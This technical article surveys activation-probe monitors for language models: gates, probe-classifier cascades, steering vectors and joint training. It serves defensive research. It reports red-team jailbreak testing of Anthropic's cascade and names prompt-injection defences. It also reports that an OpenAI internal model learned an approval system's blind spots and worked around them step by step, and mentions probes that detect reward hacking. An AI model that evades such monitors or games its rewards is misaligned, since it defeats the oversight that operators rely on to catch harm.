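| A vector steers the model, but no decoder finds the answer without it | The vector is enough to produce the behaviour, as Nadaf found | Whether a similar state occurs in normal runs |
| A probe predicts a choice, and steering along its direction changes the choice and beats its control | The direction overlaps with something that affects the choice, as Esakkiraja and colleagues found for tool calls | How much of the reading the model uses, and whether it reflects the situation or the decision |
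| Confidence predicts abstention, and opposite pushes have opposite effects | A state tied to the choice affects it, as Kumaran and colleagues found | Whether that state is confidence or the decision itself |
| The probe succeeds, and erasure, patching and steering at the same place all beat their controls | The state is probably causally used for the inputs tested | Whether the result holds for other inputs and models |

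## Gating: letting a reading block, escalate or withhold a response

An engineer who builds a gate does not have to know whether the model uses the state that the probe reads. The gate acts on text that the model has already computed. If y is the model's response, S the monitor's score and τ the threshold, the user receives:

y, if S < τ

a refusal, a delay or a different answer, if S ≥ τ

If most responses with high monitoring scores are harmful, withholding high-scoring responses will mostly withhold harmful ones. This is true whether the internal state behind the score caused the harm or only occurred alongside it.

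For a gate to work, its score must track harm in live traffic. McKenzie and colleagues' probe stopped rating a question as high-stakes once they deleted the word "emergency", so a gate built on it would fail whenever someone rephrased the question that way. Causal evidence might help, since a state the model needs in order to misbehave is probably harder to avoid than a cue that usually accompanies misbehavior.

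*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes a gate whose probe reads a different direction from the one used for steering. The probe scores the first few tokens of a response, and if the score is high, the software stops generation and substitutes a refusal. On seven models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.968, and the gate stopped every attack of one well-known type. The paper concludes that the probe detects harm in a different part of the activation space from the part that refusal steering changes.

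### Choosing an action

The software can stop generation, which leaves the user with the text that has already arrived, or replace the whole response with a refusal. It can also hold the response while a more accurate classifier or a human reviewer examines it. If the score predicts error instead of harm, the software can abstain from answering.

The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a response is harmful, F the cost of a false block and M the cost of a miss. Blocking has the lower expected cost when:

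(1 − p) · F < p · M, or p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false block, the operator should block when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. A short delay for a second check is much less disruptive than a refusal, so escalation makes sense at a lower p.

A probe's output probability usually differs from this p. Suppose an engineer fits a probe to data that is half harmful, and it gives an exchange a 0.99 probability of harm, or odds of 99 to 1. If only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful on the live service, the odds become 99 × (1 / 9,999), or about 1 to 100. The real chance of harm is about 1%, even if the probe's probabilities were accurate for its training data. That is too low to justify a refusal at the costs above, but it could justify a second check.

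### Two thresholds and a second classifier

A cascade sends only some cases to an expensive classifier. Kramár and colleagues placed their cyber-misuse probe in front of a prompted Gemini model and used two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- allow the prompt, if S ≤ τ₁
- use the language model's verdict, if τ₁ < S < τ₂
- flag the prompt, if S ≥ τ₂

The probe alone settles cases with very low or very high scores. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more prompts to the language model and uses more compute.

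With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second classifier, passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower weighted error than either Flash alone (2.04%) or the probe alone (2.64%). Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. If every prompt cost the same to read, passing on 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything. The lower figure presumably comes from a setting that passes on fewer prompts, or mostly short ones.

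Beyond the best setting, passing more prompts to Flash raised the error again, presumably because Flash overruled the probe in cases the probe had got right. Flash was also a better second classifier than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost. However, the error bars of most settings overlap, and the researchers traced the curves on their test data, so the best setting may do slightly worse on new prompts.

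A second classifier matters most when harm is rare. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, only 90 of the monitor's 1,090 or so alarms were right. Suppose a second classifier reads those 1,090 exchanges, keeps 95% of the true alarms and clears 95% of the false ones:

true alarms left = 0.95 × 90 ≈ 86

false alarms left = 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

precision = 86 / (86 + 50) ≈ 63%

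The share of blocks that are correct rises from 8% to 63%, but the system misses about four more harmful exchanges, and the second classifier has to process about 0.1% of the traffic.

The two 95% figures have to hold for the exchanges that the first stage passes on, which are harder to classify than average. If a security engineer's question sets off the probe, a language model may well misclassify it too. If the second classifier cleared only 80% of the false alarms, 200 would remain and 30% of blocks would be correct.

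### Anthropic's cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the exchange at every token while Claude writes. The sliding-window average used in training covers M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

The researchers set M to 16. If one token scores +8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, so the single high score has little effect.

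Training a probe for this job is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score the exchange before it is complete. Two exchanges may begin identically and only one of them turn harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probability for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Anthropic's researchers therefore weighted the loss at each token by:

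weightₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / T) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ / T)

T, which was set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on high scores. A harmless opening with low scores gets almost no weight, so the probe isn't penalized for scoring it correctly. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange gets a lot of weight, which is appropriate because a single alarm can block the rest of a response.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

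z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

In the Gemini cascade, the language model's classification replaces the probe's in the middle range. Here the probe's score still counts after escalation, so a high probe score can outweigh a weak contrary result from the classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, compares escalation to referring a request to a manager. The first stage can have more false alarms because its alarms don't directly cause refusals.

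The researchers tested the combination on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attempts to get round Claude's safeguards. It let fewer attacks through than either classifier alone or a pair of text classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. This is some evidence that activations provide information beyond the text, but the probe used activations from a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The probe's advantage may come from that model's better understanding of the exchange, and another copy of the same model might get as much information from the transcript.

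The paper compares four systems. A method counts as a serious vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Compute, relative to the first system | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and response | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
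| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth of the compute of the single classifier and an eighth of the compute of the text-only cascade. Some of the fortyfold saving came from an updated text classifier, which cut compute to a third without any probes. The final system flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for a system published in 2025. But the two systems in the middle of the table flagged slightly less than the final one, so the probe reduced the defence's compute without reducing refusals.

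Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no method that got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. This is a good result, but it does not establish that the system is more robust than the others, because with only one discovery the true rate could be from about 0.0001 to 0.03 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, a range that includes the rates of all four systems. The bounty testers also found no method that got the text-only cascade to answer every question, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

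### Running the gate without letting it act

The final system's traffic figures come from a shadow deployment, in which Anthropic ran the cascade on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. A system built to block responses still passes the removal test while its decisions are only logged.

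This mode gives good estimates of how often a gate would act and how often it would do so wrongly. Live traffic supplies far more examples than a test set, and they come from the people who will use the service. The flag rate also puts an upper bound on the false positive rate without any labels. If the system flags 500 exchanges in a million, and harm is rare, it flags at most about 0.05% of harmless exchanges. Reviewers can then read the flagged exchanges to estimate how many of the blocks would have been right.

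Missed cases are much harder to count. The monitor in the example misses 10 harmful exchanges and leaves about 999,000 unflagged, so a reviewer picking unflagged exchanges at random would have to read about 100,000 to find each miss. Operators therefore need known harmful examples or hired attackers to measure recall.

A shadow deployment also can't show how people respond to a block, because its monitor doesn't block anything. A legitimate user might rephrase, complain or leave, and an attacker might use each refusal to find out what gets through. If an older safeguard is still blocking some responses, the log also won't show how those exchanges would have continued.

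A monitor that does not change a model's text can still slow its generation. In *Undercurrent*, which describes a software library for running probes on live models, Khatri (2026) tested a background probe that took about twice as long per token as the model. When the software discarded readings that the probe could not keep up with, generation ran at normal speed, but about half the readings were lost. When generation waited for the probe, no readings were lost, but output speed fell by 53%. An operator who wants a complete log from a slow probe may therefore have to accept slower responses. An operator who discards readings has to count them, because a harmful passage may be in the missing half.

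### Before, during or after the response

A gate on the prompt can act before the model writes anything useful. Khatri demonstrated this with a toxicity probe on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The probe read the last token of an insulting prompt, and the software stopped the response after one token, a line break. But a prompt-only gate also blocks the response in cases where the model might have refused or given a harmless answer anyway.

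A gate that checks the complete response has the most information, but the user has to wait for the check to finish. If the software displays the response before then, the gate can only remove text that the user may already have read.

Checking during generation is a compromise. Khatri notes that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, plans each step before checking whether to stop a request. It therefore generates at least one more token after the one that triggered the alarm. To keep that extra token from the user, the service has to hold each token until its score arrives.

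In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI measured how holding tokens this way affects the speed of the company's Beam model. Their probe has about 350,000 parameters and updates a running summary of the conversation at every token. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a GPU with the model, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own GPU reduced the loss in output to 0.6% but increased the number of GPUs needed from four to five.

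Fast scoring does not guarantee an early alarm. Alfano and colleagues divided agents' sessions into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label the chunks. Among 2,828 sessions with harmful chunks, the first alarm came:

- before the first harmful chunk in 279 sessions;
- during it in 1,586;
- after it in 795;
- never in 168.

The probe detected 94% of the harmful sessions, but in 28% of all harmful sessions the alarm came only after the first harmful chunk had ended. An alarm that late cannot prevent the first harmful step, though it may still come in time to suspend the account.

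The gate also needs a default for when the probe crashes or takes too long. It can fail open and let the response continue, or fail closed and stop it. Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed where unchecked output is worse than an interrupted response. A gate that fails open gives no protection during an outage, and the only sign in its log may be a drop in flags.

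### The cost of false blocks

False blocks accumulate over long sessions. If a gate wrongly flags 0.05% of exchanges and its errors are independent, a session of 100 exchanges has about a 5% chance of an interruption:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Alfano and colleagues therefore set their threshold by session, allowing an alarm in at most 5% of the harmless sessions in their validation data. At that setting, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test data, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. For whole sessions, the two were almost equal, with the probe detecting 94.1% and Kimi K3 92.6%. The probe was better at locating the harm within a session, which is useful for blocking one action while letting the rest of the session continue.

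The comparison probably favours the probe, because its training labels came from the same elaborate process as the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one call per chunk. The probe also flagged more of the chunks labelled harmless, 10.8% against Kimi K3's 7.2%. Most of the probe's false flags were in sessions that contained harm elsewhere, and when the researchers read some of the flagged chunks, many seemed harmful.

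Interruptions were much rarer in ordinary work. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. The text classifiers flagged at most 0.09%, although they judged whole sessions and used separately chosen thresholds. A stricter threshold also reduced the probe's rate to 0.09%, but it lowered the share of harmful chunks the probe detected in the main test from 93% to 65%.

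False alarms also varied with the source of the data. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless synthetic sessions and 6.9% of harmless sessions from real deployments. An operator who had tested only on synthetic sessions would have expected harmless sessions to be interrupted at less than half the real rate, which is a good reason to run a shadow deployment first.

### Gates on agents' actions

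An agent can delete a file or send a message before anyone reads its report, so a gate has to act before the software executes the command. Alfano and colleagues label an agent's reasoning and the command it leads to as one chunk, so an alarm during the reasoning counts as correct and leaves time to stop the command. In one simulated session, a user presented the destruction of billing records as routine clean-up. The probe flagged the request and then the chunk containing the agent's reasoning and command, while Kimi K3 flagged neither. *AASE* (2026) proposes a similar use of activations, Agent Action Gating, to defend against prompt injection, where an attacker puts instructions in material that an agent reads.

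They also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. They counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response, and the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The program that generated the attacks received no feedback from the probe, so this result doesn't show how well the probe would stop an attacker who adapts to it. Even against these recorded attacks, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

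Blocking an action changes what an agent does next, because the agent usually receives a message that the action failed and the model computes its next step from that message. The gate therefore affects the model's computation on later steps, though not on the blocked one. OpenAI warns that a long-running model can learn the blind spots of an approval system and work around them. One of its internal models did something similar, through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and added monitoring of whole sessions. IT Brief UK reports that the new system can pause a session if the model seems to be bypassing an instruction or a safety boundary. A monitor of this kind could read text, activations or both.

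In the second half of 2026, several developers reported using or preparing such monitors. In October, OpenAI described its layered system, which starts with activation probes. SecurityWeek reports that the company's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors. Probes need little compute, so most of that presumably goes to the language models. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect in real time when an agent is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Reflection AI published instructions for adding its probe to vLLM and SGLang, another program for running language models, so that other operators can hold tokens until the scores arrive.

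## Steering: writing a correction back into the model

A gate can withhold a wrong answer but can't correct it. Steering might correct it if pushing the model towards the internal state that usually accompanies right answers also causes the model to produce one. Steering has worked for behaviours such as refusing a request, but it has mostly failed to correct errors of reasoning, even when a probe could detect them.

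### Making a steering vector

The simplest steering vector is a difference of means, as in the causal tests. Here the two groups are examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, and α is again the strength:

v = mean(h, wanted) − mean(h, unwanted)

h′ = h + α · v

To compute a refusal vector, *AlphaSteer* (2025) averages the activations at the last token of each prompt, separately for prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers.

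Published methods differ in how many examples they use and where they intervene. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes three. Activation Addition takes the difference between the activations of two prompts and adds it at one token. Contrastive Activation Addition averages this difference over many pairs of prompts and adds the result at every token of the response. Inference-Time Intervention fits a probe to each attention head and intervenes only on the heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones.

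A probe's weights can also serve as the vector, but they may point in a different direction from the difference of means. Suppose two of the numbers in an activation are:

h₁ = c + n

h₂ = n

Here c is 1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, and n is unrelated variation that averages zero. The best linear probe computes h₁ − h₂, which equals c exactly, so its weights are (1, −1). The difference of means is (2, 0), which is a worse detector than the probe's weights but better for steering because adding it leaves h₂ unchanged. Adding the probe's weights would lower h₂, which is unrelated to whether the answer is right, and could disturb whatever the model uses h₂ for.

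The right value of α depends on the size of the activations. Esakkiraja and colleagues multiplied their tool-call vector by 4 to 12 in most tests, but by 10 to 30 for one combination of model and benchmark where the activations were much larger. Engineers usually try several strengths and keep the one that works best on examples set aside for tuning. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) instead tries up to five strengths for each input and uses the smallest one that changes the response as intended.

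### Good detectors can steer badly

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma 2 models. Each method had to recognise passages that contained the concept, for detection, and make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions, for steering. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

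Some of the methods used sparse autoencoders, which express an activation as a combination of learned directions called features. The results in the table are averages over two layers in each of the two models.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
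| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The probe and the difference of means were equally good detectors, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. For every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

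Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that these results understate how well sparse autoencoders can steer. They labelled features using tagged forum posts and chose a separate steering strength for each. The features then steered almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but not as well as prompting. They also discarded features that scored badly on a measure of influence on the output, so the remaining features were partly selected for their ability to steer.

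In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) also found that prompting worked better than changing activations, which often made the text less coherent. They suspect that probes and steering vectors pick up spurious correlations in their training examples. Prompting is an easy alternative for adding a known topic, but an operator usually can't tell a model in advance which of its answers will be wrong.

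### Letting a reading decide when to steer

A vector added to every response also affects responses that needed no change. Conditional steering avoids some of this damage by using a reading to decide when to intervene. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, write the general form as:

h′ = h + α · g(h) · v

The function g(h) lies between 0 and 1. If it is always 1, the steering is unconditional.

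Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used this approach to make models refuse harmful requests. Their system has three parts:

- **Monitor.** The software measures how closely the activation aligns with a "condition vector" made from harmful and harmless prompts.
- **Gate.** If the similarity passes a threshold, g is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
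- **Actuator.** When g is 1, the software adds a refusal vector at chosen layers for the rest of the response.

Unlike the gates on prompts and responses, this one lets through a change to the model's computation.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
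| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Adding the refusal vector without the condition made the models refuse harmless prompts too. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, so the test gives little evidence of how often the system would refuse a legitimate question about a sensitive subject.

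The gate can also limit which numbers in the activation change. Fereidouni and colleagues took a method that scales the push by a probe's output and applied the push only to numbers that currently looked more typical of toxic text than of harmless text. With the same limit on lost capability, the original method cut Gemma-3 4B's rate of toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.52%, and the restricted version cut it to 0.48%.

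Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, used steering to correct a behaviour that didn't match the reading. A probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B could tell whether a request needed a tool with an AUROC of 0.9996, yet the model often failed to call one. If p is the probe's probability that the request needs a tool, their gate is:

g = 1, if p > τ

g = −1, if p < 1 − τ

g = 0, otherwise

The software therefore pushes the model towards a tool call, away from one, or not at all, and it does this only once, at the last token of the prompt. This raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.18 to 0.50 and cut the false positive rate from 15% to 5%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on the probability of a tool call. An F1 score of 0.50 is still much lower than the probe's accuracy suggests is possible, but the probe can't write the tool call.

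### Counting corrections and damage

Steering can spoil right answers as well as correct wrong ones. Let a be the share of answers that were right before steering, c the share of wrong answers it corrects, and d the share of right answers it spoils. The change in accuracy is:

change = (1 − a) · c − a · d

Steering helps only if c / d is greater than a / (1 − a). For a model that is right 65% of the time, c must be about 1.9 times d. For a model that is right 95% of the time, it must be more than 19 times d. A monitor can make this easier by limiting steering to answers that are probably wrong. If it triggers on a share r of the wrong answers and f of the right ones, and steering works equally well on the cases it selects, the condition becomes:

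(r · c) / (f · d) > a / (1 − a)

### Medical triage: a good probe and few corrections

*Interpretability without actionability* tested whether steering could make models recognise more medical hazards. It used 400 short texts, each a description of a patient or a message from one, and doctors had judged 144 of them hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the hazards, or 45%. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

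The researchers tried three kinds of intervention on this model and a fourth on Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through labelled medical concepts. The table gives the best or main result for each.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Setting sparse autoencoder features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
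| Adding a correction vector at layer 22 of Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a correction vector at layer 23 of Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Suppressing random concepts in Steerling-8B corrected 26 misses and lost 29 detections, so the targeted version was no better than chance. The last two interventions are nearly identical, since both add the average difference between detected and missed hazards, at adjacent layers. The stronger one, at layer 23, detected a net 15 more hazards and raised the detection rate to 56%. Its vector came from the same 144 hazards used to test it, so the gain might be smaller on new patients.

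The gap between the probe and the model's behaviour is also smaller than the paper suggests. It reports a gap of 53 percentage points by subtracting a 45% detection rate from a 98% AUROC, but these measure different things. Doctors had also written half of the cases, and 66% of those were hazardous, compared with 6% of the real messages. A probe that detected only where a case came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.83:

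AUROC = (132/144 + 188/256) / 2 ≈ 0.83

The software that scored the responses often missed urgent advice in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". An improved version raised Qwen's detection rate before steering from 45% to 73%. By that count, about half of the apparent misses were scoring errors, so steering had nothing to correct in them.

### Liu's study of "overthinking"

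*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested steering on medical exam questions that a model often gets right. The main model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 10,178 training questions ten times each, reasoning step by step.

Liu labels a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model got the same question right in at least 60% of its attempts and the wrong response was longer than 200 tokens. More than 99% of wrong responses were that long, so in practice the label means a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right. Liu makes no claim about what happens inside the model. About 31% of wrong responses fit the definition. Most of the others contained false medical facts or faulty logic.

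#### What the probe could detect

A probe on the activation at the last token of each finished response was used to distinguish overthinking from the other two kinds of error. The abstract reports a "balanced accuracy" of 71.6%, but the body of the paper gives that figure as plain accuracy. Two-thirds of the examples were other errors, so always guessing "not overthinking" would score 66.7%. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 62.3%. It correctly classified 90% of the other errors but only 34% of the overthinking. A separate probe distinguished overthinking from correct responses with 81.5% accuracy.

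#### Twenty-nine attempts at correction

Liu then tried to improve the model's answers to 1,273 test questions, using vectors that pointed from the average activation of wrong responses towards that of correct ones. Liu tested 29 configurations in five families: differences of means, probe weights, steering at several layers, vectors from the end of the prompt, and combinations of up to five directions. At a typical strength of 1.5, the added vector was about 17% of the size of the residual stream.

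None of the 29 interventions reliably improved accuracy. The table shows some of them, followed by two others. The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the intervention had no effect.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy (points) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for the detected type of error, one layer | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| The same, three layers | +0.2 | 0.96 |
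| Vector from the end of the prompt | +1.6 | 0.24 |
| Overthinking probe's weights, strength 1.5 | +1.5 | 0.30 |
| Overthinking probe's weights, strength 3 | −3.8 | 0.010 |
| Direction shared by all three types of error | −12.1 | below 0.001 |
| Erasing the overthinking direction | −3.6 | 0.010 |
| Small neural network trained to edit activations | +2.8 | 0.025 |

The abstract says that all 29 configurations had an effect near zero, but several did clear harm. Even those with no net effect changed many answers. The first one in the table corrected 32.0% of wrong answers and spoiled 17.4% of right ones. With a baseline accuracy of 65.1%, the two cancel:

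0.349 × 0.320 − 0.651 × 0.174 ≈ −0.002

Some of these answers would have changed anyway, because the model sampled its tokens at random and its unsteered accuracy varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run. Each test had only about a 20% chance of detecting a gain of the size Liu was looking for, so one configuration might have a small benefit. The consistent results across all 29 configurations make a large benefit unlikely.

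Steering also failed on 300 science and maths questions and on Qwen2.5-7B, where nine configurations changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. None of ten prompt variants reliably helped either.

#### Damage from erasure

Next, Liu erased the overthinking direction at layer 16. With d as a unit vector along it, and without subtracting the average activation first, the edit is:

h̃ = h − (d · h) d

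Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while removing random directions in a smaller test had almost no effect on average. The abstract attributes this result to LEACE, but according to the body of the paper, the method was this simpler projection, and full LEACE has not been tested. A variant closer to LEACE reduced accuracy by 2.1 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

Liu concludes that the direction d overlaps with computation the model needs, or is itself needed for correct reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the projection also removes the component along d that all activations share, which may push every activation to unusual values. The random controls don't fully rule this out, because activations would typically share a much smaller component along a random direction.

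#### The refusal control

To check that the steering software worked, Liu used it to change refusals. The model refused 4 of 50 borderline prompts without steering and 9 of 50 under the most effective steering towards refusal. Steering towards compliance made little difference. The model refused seven prompts more often when steered towards refusal than when steered towards compliance, and it refused none less often, a result that would be unlikely by chance.

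The software therefore worked, but this is a weak demonstration of steering. The control used layers 26 to 28 and strengths of 2 to 6, whereas the medical tests on the same model used layers 11 to 19 and strengths up to 3, so it doesn't show that the medical tests used suitable layers or strengths.

### Why detection did not lead to correction

**Shared directions.** Liu's main explanation is that the direction for overthinking is entangled with others the task needs. To measure this, Liu averaged the vectors for the three types of error and calculated how much of the overthinking vector lay outside that shared direction. With u as a unit vector along the average:

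specificity = ‖v − (v · u) u‖² / ‖v‖²

The result was 0.119 for Llama and 0.152 for Qwen, so 85% to 88% of the vector was shared. This shows that the three types of error look alike in the activations, but not that medical reasoning depends on what they share. The damage from steering along the shared direction and from erasure is better evidence of that dependence.

The refusal direction had a specificity of 0.999, and Liu suggests that high specificity might predict successful steering. But almost any direction unrelated to medical errors would score that high. A random direction in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.9998.

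**Wrong layer or time.** Most of Liu's vectors came from the end of a finished response, but steering has to act while the model is still reasoning. A difference that appears after the answer may be a result of the error, in which case adding it earlier would not remove the cause. A probe could barely detect overthinking before the response began (54.4% balanced accuracy). Using the same vector earlier did not help. In a supplementary test, steering only the first half of the response reduced accuracy by 11 points, compared with 7 points for steering the whole response or only the second half. Steering at three or five layers didn't help either, but Liu did not try the late layers that worked for refusal.

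Steering for longer may also matter. Esakkiraja and colleagues prevented 49% of Qwen3-4B's tool calls on one benchmark, but the same push prevented only 18% when the model didn't reason before deciding.

**Resistance by later layers.** *Interpretability without actionability* found that edits to sparse autoencoder features changed no outcomes, and suggests that later layers compensated for them. An edit that was too small, or that never reached the model, would also have changed nothing. Resistance doesn't explain Liu's results, because steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail, though the changes didn't favour the right answers.

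**Limits of fixed linear edits.** A fixed vector adds the same numbers to every activation, but its effect depends on the activation and the later layers, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out. This is less of a problem for refusal, which is much the same behaviour whatever the request, than for medical questions, which each have a different right answer. In Liu's data, the spread of activations within each group was also two to four times the distance between the group averages.

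Liu's small neural network calculates a different edit for each activation. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, for a gain of 2.8 points. This is some evidence that a more flexible edit can help, although baseline accuracy varied by more than that between runs. Other recent methods scale or rotate activations (*Where Steering Signals Come From*, 2026).

Using a probe to choose when to steer did not solve the problem. On 300 questions, Liu's best conditional version gained 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. The probe had been trained on finished responses. When Liu applied it during the reasoning, it put the probability of a wrong answer above 50% at over 93% of tokens, so steering was on almost all the time.

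The limits of a fixed vector and the mismatch in timing seem to explain Liu's results best. Shared directions could explain the damage, but Liu's measure of overlap does not establish that they do.

### What remains useful when correction fails

A failed correction shows that adding a particular vector at the chosen layers, tokens and strength did not help on the inputs tested. The model may still use the state the monitor reads, perhaps in a way that depends on other activations or through a copy elsewhere. The monitor's reading may also be useful for something other than steering.

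Liu used the same kind of activations to decide when the model should abstain. A separate probe at layer 21 predicted whether a finished answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.716 on held-out training responses and 0.610 on the test questions. The best of five simple uncertainty measures, which included the probability of the most likely token, reached 0.569. Keeping only the 60% of answers that the probe rated highest gave an accuracy of 72.3%, 5.5 points above the accuracy on all questions.

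An AUROC of 0.610 is modest. Asking the model to state its confidence gave 0.635, but the changed prompt made its answers less accurate. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on all the questions to 72.7%, but required ten responses per question. The probe needs only one response and doesn't change it, but someone else has to answer the other 40% of the questions.

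## Training a model with a monitor attached

Gates and steering vectors act on one response at a time, while training affects every later response. During training, an engineer can use a monitor's readings to choose examples, compare versions of the model, or reward answers that get a good reading. A monitor can also change a model during training even if nobody uses its readings.

### How an unused monitor can change a model

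Fitting a probe to a frozen model can't change the model. In joint training, the model and the monitor learn at the same time from a combined loss:

L = main(θ) + λ · aux(θ, φ)

Here θ is the model's weights, φ is the monitor's weights, and λ is the coefficient on the auxiliary loss. The monitor's error depends on θ as well as φ, because the monitor reads activations that θ produces. The optimiser can therefore reduce that error by improving the monitor or by changing the model so that its activations are easier to read.

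Suppose the model and the monitor share a single weight w. The main loss is (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. The monitor's error is w², and λ is 0.05:

L = (w − 1)² + 0.05w²

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

2(w − 1) + 0.1w = 0

w = 2 / 2.1 ≈ 0.952

The auxiliary term moves the best w from 1 to about 0.952, even though the monitor's output doesn't feed into the model's output. With λ = 1, the best w would be 0.5.

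The engineer can prevent this by blocking the monitor's gradient, the slope the optimiser uses to change each weight, from reaching the model. The monitor still learns from its error, but the error no longer contributes to the slope for w. That leaves 2(w − 1) = 0, and the best w is 1 again. Alain and Bengio blocked the gradient from their probes for this reason. Some training software limits the total size of each update. If it counts the monitor's gradients towards that limit, a large monitor error can still change the model's updates.

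The removal test can't detect this kind of influence, because the change is already in the weights. To measure the effect of joint training, an engineer has to train comparison models without the monitor or with its gradient blocked. Each setup needs several runs, because different random seeds produce different models even when the setup is the same. The effect may also be good, since in a real network an auxiliary loss sometimes helps the model learn features that it would learn only slowly from the main loss.

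### Self-monitoring in a predator-prey world

*Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, by Ying Xie, tested whether self-monitoring modules help an agent that trains with them. The agent is on a ring with five food sources and two predators slower than itself. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays still. It earns 1 point for eating and loses 5 when a predator catches it. It also loses points inside a danger zone that periodically sweeps round the ring.

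The agent is a small recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. It has three levels, for fast, medium and slow changes. Xie added three modules that read these states:

- **Metacognition** estimates the agent's confidence and uncertainty, and how much attention each level deserves. It also measures surprise, which is the error in its own prediction of the next internal state.
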